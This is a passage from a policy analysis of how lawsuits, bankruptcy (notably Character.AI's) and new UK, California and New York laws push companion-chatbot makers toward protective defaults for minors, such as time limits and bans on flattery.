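Meta could pay its $4.2 million share of the Los Angeles award out of a few minutes' revenue. The verdict matters because it gave both sides an idea of what thousands of similar cases then pending might be worth. If 5,000 plaintiffs each had a one-in-five chance of winning the same sum from Meta, its expected damages would be $4.2 billion. The New Mexico penalty shows that a state can win a large sum in a single case.

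Instagram changed its most important defaults well before either verdict. In September 2024, Meta began moving teenagers into accounts that were private by default, limited who could message them and muted notifications overnight. Families had been suing for more than two years by then, and dozens of states had sued Meta in October 2023. Congress was also considering a children's online safety bill, so the lawsuits were not the only pressure on Meta. The timing still suggests that companies respond to the risk of losing and don't necessarily wait for a verdict.

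### Companies that cannot pay

The economist Steven Shavell analysed another limit on liability in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company cannot lose more than it has, so one with few assets has too little reason to prevent harm that would cost more than it could pay.

Suppose a company that drops its default has a one-in-ten chance of owing 30. If it has at least 30 to lose, the expected penalty is 3. If it has only 15, it goes bankrupt when it loses the case, the victims receive half of what it owes them, and the expected penalty is 1.5. Two such companies would both drop the default. Doubling the award to 60 would not change their decision, because they still couldn't lose more than 15. Doubling the chance of liability to one in five would raise the expected penalty to 3. For small companies, making harm easier to prove therefore deters more than increasing the award.

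A poor company can also profit from competing against a rich one. If the rich company faces an expected penalty of 3.5 and the poor one 1.5, the poor company drops the default and earns 11.5, while the rich company keeps it and earns 6. Small apps without protections could therefore take users from a large company because they could not compensate anyone they hurt.

Shavell also found that companies with few assets have too much incentive to enter risky businesses and too little to buy insurance. A full policy would cost the poor company at least 3, but without one it expects to lose only 1.5, because its victims would bear the rest.

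Plaintiffs can reduce the risk that a developer cannot pay damages by also suing a wealthier partner. Because Google was also a defendant in the Garcia case, the family did not have to rely on Character.AI's assets alone. Many companion apps build on models from larger companies, but a supplier that did not help design the app would have a better defence.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, it blamed both its costs and its legal and regulatory problems. Bot Mutiny reports figures from a declaration by the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, who had succeeded Anand. The 2026 figures below are monthly averages for January to August.

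| Item | $ million a month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing, 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, 2026 | 2.5 |
| Revenue from all sources, best month ever | 5.3 |
| Subscription revenue, best month ever | 2.8 |

Character.ai's revenue in its best month would not have covered its reduced monthly computing bill for 2026. Computing and staff together cost about $4.2 million a month more than that revenue, before legal expenses. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged in its filings that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. Restrictions on teenagers may have reduced revenue further, but they can't explain the gap, which existed before the company banned teenagers from open-ended chat.

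Legal risk also made it harder for Character.ai to find a buyer or investor. Starting in August 2025, an investment bank approached about 28 candidates and received one proposal, which proved unworkable. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a declaration saying that many of them were impressed by the product and its users but felt that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great". The company's banker was trying to persuade the judge to allow a quick auction, so he had a reason to stress how thorough the search had been. Still, the account suggests that liability can discipline a company through investors before any court orders it to pay. They were worried about the harm the company had allegedly caused, which stronger protections from the start might have reduced.

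Disney opened the bidding with $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology. It also hired most of the staff and expects to spend about $180 million on some 65 of them over three years. Rijo (2026), in *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company*, points out that the $180 million goes directly to the employees, so creditors have a claim only on the $20 million. An AI company's most valuable asset may be its staff, who can leave before a claimant collects anything. The most a company can lose in court may therefore be much less than investors once thought it was worth, which for Character.AI was $1 billion in 2023.

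Character.AI, however, still had $59.4 million in cash, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*, and it estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million. At an auction in early December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models. About $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A judge is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

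People with claims against Character.AI will probably have to seek payment from the money left after bankruptcy costs. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) explains that it is asking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, which would generally prevent people from suing the buyer over past harm. The company also does not regard its users as creditors and proposed to inform them through blog posts and links in the app (Rijo, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*, 2026). Someone who has not yet connected an injury with the app could easily miss the chance to file a claim.

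Character.AI's technology is likely to outlast the company. Disney's licence covers the code for training, safety and running the chatbot, and the winning bidder plans to keep the app open. The bidder has promised to maintain Character.AI's safety and privacy standards, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), but this promise is no more binding than other companies' voluntary promises. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the standard sale contract included none of them. The judge could still add conditions when approving the sale.

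The states have also asked the judge to exclude some sensitive data and the models trained on it. Character.AI has since said it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. Jones argues this isn't enough, because a model may retain traces of the conversations it learned from. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data, including a weight-loss company that had collected information from children. If buyers feared such an order, they would pay less for a company that had misused data, and its owners would have more reason to protect users while the business was still healthy.

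### Objections to relying on liability

Lawsuits are slow, and Garcia's lasted two years without reaching a trial. If a company discounts future costs at 10% a year, an award of 30 paid after four years is equivalent to a cost of about 20.5 when the company chooses its default. With a one-in-ten chance of paying, the expected penalty falls from 3 to about 2.05, which would lead only one of the two companies to keep the default. Managers judged on the next six months of revenue may ignore the penalty.

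Confidential settlements also weaken deterrence, because other companies don't learn how much the defendant paid, and outsiders may never see the internal documents that would show which design decision caused the harm. But families may need the money and may not want to relive a child's death at a trial, so banning such settlements would hurt the people the law is meant to help. Courts could let families keep the amount private while requiring the company to disclose any safety changes it agreed to make.

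Fear of liability can also make companies too cautious. Suppose a chatbot helps 1,000 people through a crisis and makes things worse for ten others. The ten may sue, but the company earns nothing from the harm it prevented, so it may have the chatbot give a hotline number and end every such conversation. People who would never call a hotline would then lose the chatbot's help. A negligence rule reduces this problem if courts consider the benefits of a conversation as well as its dangers, and a company can defend itself with evidence that its approach helps people overall.

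Liability may favour rich companies too, because they can afford lawyers and survive a bad verdict. Defending one serious case could ruin a careful start-up even if it won. But a start-up with no assets has little to fear from an award, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem. The companies under most pressure may therefore be those large enough to attract lawsuits but not rich enough to survive them.

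### Compulsory insurance

Governments could require chatbot companies to carry liability insurance, as they do with drivers. In the game, a company with only 15 to lose would need a policy covering the full 30. Victims would then receive everything a court awarded them. The insurer would charge at least 3 to a company that had dropped the default. If a company that kept the default paid almost nothing, both companies would have a reason to keep it.

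This works only if the insurer can tell the two companies apart. Shavell (2005) found that compulsory insurance works best when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. If the insurer charged both companies the same premium, neither would pay more for dropping the default. Compulsory insurance would then deter the poor company less than having no insurance, when it expected to lose 1.5. Insurers could check age assurance and parental alerts much more easily than a chatbot's tone. They could also make the company pay the first part of any claim itself.

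Insurers may not want to cover AI products. In late 2025 several large insurers, including AIG, asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some corporate policies. If no insurer would cover a companion app, a legal requirement to have insurance would amount to a ban. That might be reasonable if the app were too dangerous to insure at any price, but it would be much harder to justify if insurers only lacked the data to set a price. Lawmakers could start by requiring a small amount of coverage and raise it as claims and safety tests gave insurers a better idea of the risk.

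## Laws that require protective defaults

A legislature can require a protection without waiting for harm to occur, as a court must before awarding damages. Britain did this for children's privacy in 2021, and companies have had five years to respond, so its rules provide the best evidence on whether a law can change defaults. Chatbot laws are much newer. Some require a default that a parent or user can change. Others set a hard limit, make companies disclose information, or impose a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm.

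### The UK Children's Code

Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, or Children's Code, covers online services that children are likely to use, including many built for adults. The Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data protection regulator, wrote the Code's 15 standards, which took full effect on 2 September 2021 after a one-year transition. Standard 7 requires settings to be "high privacy" by default unless the company can show a compelling reason for a different default, taking account of the child's best interests. Standard 12 applies the same test to features that profile children. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to £18 million or 4% of their worldwide turnover, according to the Children's Commissioner's *Protecting children's digital privacy*.

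*Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024) counted 128 child privacy and safety changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and early 2024. Of these, 63 applied by default, 37 were tools such as parental controls, 21 gave users information and seven offered support, such as ways to report a concern. In July 2021, for example, Instagram began making accounts private by default for new users under 16 (under 18 in some countries). The default group also includes some hard limits, such as Google switching off location history for under-18s with no option to turn it back on.

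The timing fits the Code. Only 12 of the 63 default changes came before 2021, and 25 came during 2021, including 21 in the summer or early autumn. Wood had to infer the link from the timing and content of the changes, because companies rarely explained them. He found only five references to legislation in their announcements, and none was to the Code.

The inference is plausible, since private accounts are the kind of default that Standard 7 requires and they arrived weeks before the deadline. But Wood had no comparison group to show what companies would have done without the Code, and *As the Children's code comes in* (Bonner, 2021) mentions that American politicians were also putting pressure on the companies that summer. The count gives trivial and major changes equal weight and misses any that the companies did not announce. Wood wrote to 50 companies for more information, and only eight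 replied. He is also a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, so he was assessing his former employer's work.

Wood measured what companies changed, but not how many children kept the settings or how much harm the settings prevented. The Code probably raised *s*, the share of children on products with the default, in the formula for the protection a market delivers.

His follow-up covers 108 changes on 70 platforms, including AI chatbots, between 2024 and 2026. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety and privacy* (2026) reports that the four large companies now mostly add tools such as parental controls, while defaults remain the most common change on other platforms. The large companies may still have their earlier defaults. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, suggests that they had already built them and moved on to measures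 that are easier to announce and harder to verify.

She also criticises a provision of Britain's Online Safety Act that treats a company as having met its safety duty if it follows the regulator's codes, because companies may then do no more than the codes require.

### California

The main chatbot rules differ in what they require and whom they protect.

| Rule | Main type | Who it protects | Status in December 2026 |
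|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | disclosure, crisis protocol | all users | in force |
| California's SB 243 | disclosure, crisis protocol, break reminder by default | all users, with extra rules for known minors | in force |
| California's SB 1119 | defaults that only a parent can change, hard limits, duty to reduce risks | under-18s | main duties start 1 July 2027 |
| New York's law on unsafe features | hard limits | under-18s | starts 1 January 2027 |
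| EU ban on "nudification" apps | hard limit | everyone | in force since 2 December |
| CHATBOT Act | parental controls | minors | proposed in Congress |

California was the second state to regulate companion chatbots, after New York, according to DLA Piper (2025). Its SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires companies to tell users they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was a person, and to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The California Legislature also required companies to remind users they know are minors to take a break, "by default" at least every three hours. This default is weak because a teenager who chats for two hours and 50 minutes every evening might never see the reminder. The head of Common Sense Media called the law "basically a Nothing Burger" and said industry pressure had watered it down, according to The Answer Detroit's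 *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, goes much further. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported it, although it bears the name of Adam Raine, whose parents are suing the company. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a minor's account must start with these settings:

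- The chatbot does not draw on earlier conversations, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17.
- Push notifications are off.
- A single session can last at most one hour.
- Total chatting time across the company's companion chatbots is at most two hours a day.

Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. If no parent links an account, the teenager is stuck with the defaults, so unlike ordinary parental controls, these settings protect children whose parents never open the app. The daily limit covers all of a company's companion chatbots, so a teenager can't reset it by opening a new chat, but they could still spend two hours on one company's chatbot and then two on a rival's.

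SB 1119 also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The requirement also covers "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context." Parents cannot turn these protections off.

Before a company releases or substantially modifies a chatbot, it must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them, which is close to a duty of care. But a modification is substantial only if it "materially changes" how the chatbot functions or performs, so a company that makes its chatbot slightly more flattering each month might never have to reassess the risks.

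Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Suppose a company would earn an extra $20 a year from each teenager by ignoring the time limits. This would be unprofitable if the company's chance of paying the full negligence penalty for each teenager were more than 0.4% a year. But a court could award much less, and a small company might not be able to pay. Families can also sue for actual harm. Complying with SB 1119 does not shield a company from other claims, so the law avoids the problem that Posos Devrani sees in Britain.

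The legislature changed the bill considerably before passing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes a June version with annual audits, punitive damages and access to audit data for researchers. The final law requires an audit only every two years, starting by 2029, and omits the other two provisions. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million need no audit until 2032. The rule on push notifications became stricter, as the June version would have stopped them only at certain hours. Business groups had opposed the bill as too prescriptive and costly for start-ups, but this doesn't prove that their opposition caused each concession.

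SB 1119 also appears to leave a temporary gap in protection for minors. It deletes SB 243's special rules for them, including the break reminder. Most California laws signed in 2026 take effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacement protections start six months later. Unless another law covers those six months, California will require less protection for minors during that time than it does now.

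### New York and other states

New York's earlier law on companion chatbots requires a crisis protocol and regular reminders that the user is not talking to a person. Its new law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, mostly sets hard limits. It bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature when a companion chatbot talks with someone under 18. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that these include flattery, sexually explicit material, encouragement of secrecy, and suggestions that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. Fox Rothschild also lists output framed as the AI's personal opinion.

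Companies must also check ages by several methods, at least one of which must not require a government identity document, and then delete the age data. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The total penalty could depend heavily on whether a court counts each message, each child or each feature as a violation.

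California's approach relies more on risk assessments and audits, while New York's bans particular features. New York therefore doesn't need to wait for a company to assess its own product, but its attorney general may have to prove that a particular reply counts as banned flattery.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. By the end of July, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, according to JCOTS. LaCasse's count that month was 12, probably because it used a narrower definition. Most of the laws aim to reduce emotional harm, including dependence and self-harm, and ten have provisions for minors. In the Associated Press report that ABC News carried, Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, said states are moving beyond disclosure and crisis protocols to regulate how chatbots work.

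### Congress and Europe

The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and push notifications. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill from October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. In late October, LaCasse described states as acting in the absence of federal legislation.

Some politicians in Washington want to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House later issued an executive order that discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempted "child safety protections". JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors because of this exemption. JCOTS also documented harm to adults, so the laws' focus on minors partly reflects what states thought they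 could safely pass.

The EU's AI Act bans "nudification" apps and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, a hard limit that protects adults as well as children. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, so its effects are not yet measurable. It does not address flattery or emotional dependence. Posos Devrani points out that the Act does not presume that a system is high-risk because children are likely to use it.

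Britain has a similar gap, because some standalone chatbots may fall outside the Online Safety Act. The UK government plans another hard limit, which would require AI chatbots to keep under-18s away from features designed for sexually explicit interaction and to use effective age assurance.

### Who escapes

The state definitions leave out some products that can talk like a companion. California excludes customer service bots, chatbots for internal productivity, video game characters and standalone voice-activated devices. Many of the excluded tools are harmless, but a child could become attached to a game character. SB 1119 also exempts chatbots that universities offer only for education and those that employers offer only to staff.

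Companies have tried to influence which products these laws cover. In September 2026, an NPR investigation by McQue described Google as helping to draft state chatbot laws while seeking exemptions for important products. A company's knowledge of its own systems can help improve a badly written bill, but an exemption for general-purpose chatbots would leave unprotected the teenagers who confide in them. Legislators could reduce this risk by basing coverage on what a product can do, as California largely does, and by publishing the changes each company requests.

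A company can also avoid most of SB 1119 by refusing to serve minors. It must still verify ages and explain publicly how it does so, but it doesn't need to limit sessions, restrain flattery or commission audits. This makes exclusion attractive to a company with few young users. Excluded children lose the product, and some may move to one with weaker checks.

### Objections to mandatory defaults

ITIF doesn't want lawmakers to copy social media rules such as time limits and general age checks. It also opposes rules on sycophancy. It prefers parental controls, industry standards and measures aimed at documented harms, and warns that companies will struggle to comply with differing state laws.

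Time limits suit chatbots less well than social media feeds. If a teenager used the same chatbot for exam revision and romantic conversation, two hours of either would count equally toward the daily limit. A parent could raise the limit, but would first have to agree to link an account.

Parental controls, which ITIF prefers, are harder to defend as a substitute for protective defaults. Wood cites evidence that few parents use such controls and that they don't work very well. The default effect suggests that many parents would also leave a protective setting alone if it were already on. A law can combine the two approaches by requiring companies to turn the protection on and letting parents change it. It also isn't clear that social media regulation failed, at least at changing defaults. Companies apparently changed many of them because of the Children's Code, although nobody has shown that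 children are much safer as a result.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to the CHATBOT Act on behalf of families. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, calls the bill a "one-size-fits-all mandate" for how teenagers use AI. ITIF considers the bill flawed but praises it for letting parents customise their child's experience. The two groups disagree about whether controls required by law give families more choice or less.

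A default that parents can change takes little choice away from most of them. It takes more from a 17-year-old whose parents refuse to take part, or who wants to discuss something that would be dangerous to reveal at home. SB 1119 partly addresses this problem. A company that detects an imminent risk of suicide may connect the child to a crisis line instead of alerting a parent, and it need not alert a parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger. But the law doesn't let older teenagers change the time limits without a parent. Lawmakers could let 16- and 17-year-olds adjust some settings while keeping the ban on romance and encouragement of self-harm.

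Age checks burden adults, who may have to hand over documents or a face scan, and many children get round them. Posos Devrani cites a British survey by the charity Internet Matters in which almost half of children thought the checks were easy to bypass, and about a third had done so. More than a quarter of parents had let their child bypass them. These figures support the case against relying on age checks alone, although most children had apparently not bypassed them.

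SB 1119 offers companies two ways to reduce the intrusion of age checks. They can rely on age information from the device or app store, much like the information Texas requires stores to pass on. Or they can skip age checks and give everyone the protections for children. The time limits would then apply to adults until the company knows they are not children, so adults who most want to stay anonymous could have the least freedom to change the product.

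Free speech is a more serious problem for New York's law. A rule against all flattery or personal opinions restricts what a chatbot can tell a child, and courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. CCIA, which is also fighting the Texas app store law, objects in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (Sepe, 2026) that the bill's vague definitions would discourage companies from offering useful AI to young people, and argues that it should cover only those under 13. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* warned that an earlier version would in effect ban minors from educational and research tools. The state Assembly still passed the measure unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

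The concern about vagueness extends beyond industry. Gluck said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a chatbot tells a 15-year-old that the opening of an essay is strong, that could be flattery or fair feedback. A cautious company might remove all praise or exclude minors. The law's rulemaking section could lead to narrower definitions. California's wording allows proportionate praise, but a court would still have to decide what is excessive. JCOTS recommends regulating design features rather than content, which would favour rules on notifications, memory and session length over rules on opinions.

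### What has changed so far

There is little evidence yet on how the American laws have affected chatbots. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors about two weeks after California enacted SB 243, but the law did not require the ban, and the company also faced lawsuits and pressure from other lawmakers. Wood's follow-up could not establish what had caused recent safety changes at AI companies. According to Posos Devrani, the follow-up suggests that American lawsuits and state laws, including proposed ones, may have contributed.

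The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers also saw no reminder to take a break during three-hour ChatGPT sessions across several chats, although SB 243 was already in force. This doesn't prove a violation, because a session might have ended just before a reminder was due. A court would also have to decide whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot and whether separate chats count as one continuing interaction.

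Australia provides a more direct example of companies responding to a regulator. The regulator, eSafety, sent four companion services formal notices demanding information about how they protected children, and found that none had meaningful age checks. Chub AI then blocked Australian users or withdrew its service, and eSafety reports that others made or promised improvements. However, these companies were under investigation, and a promised improvement may not work when a child tries to get round it.

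Chub AI's departure removed a risky product from the ordinary Australian market, but it is unclear whether its users stopped, used a virtual private network or found another companion app. American age-check laws for adult websites sent some visitors to sites that ignored the rules, but no comparable study has followed chatbot users. New York's law starts on 1 January and California's main duties start in July, so researchers could compare teenagers' use of several chatbots before and after each date. They would need to include small and foreign apps, because a teenager who switched to one would look like one who had stopped if the data came only from the largest companies.
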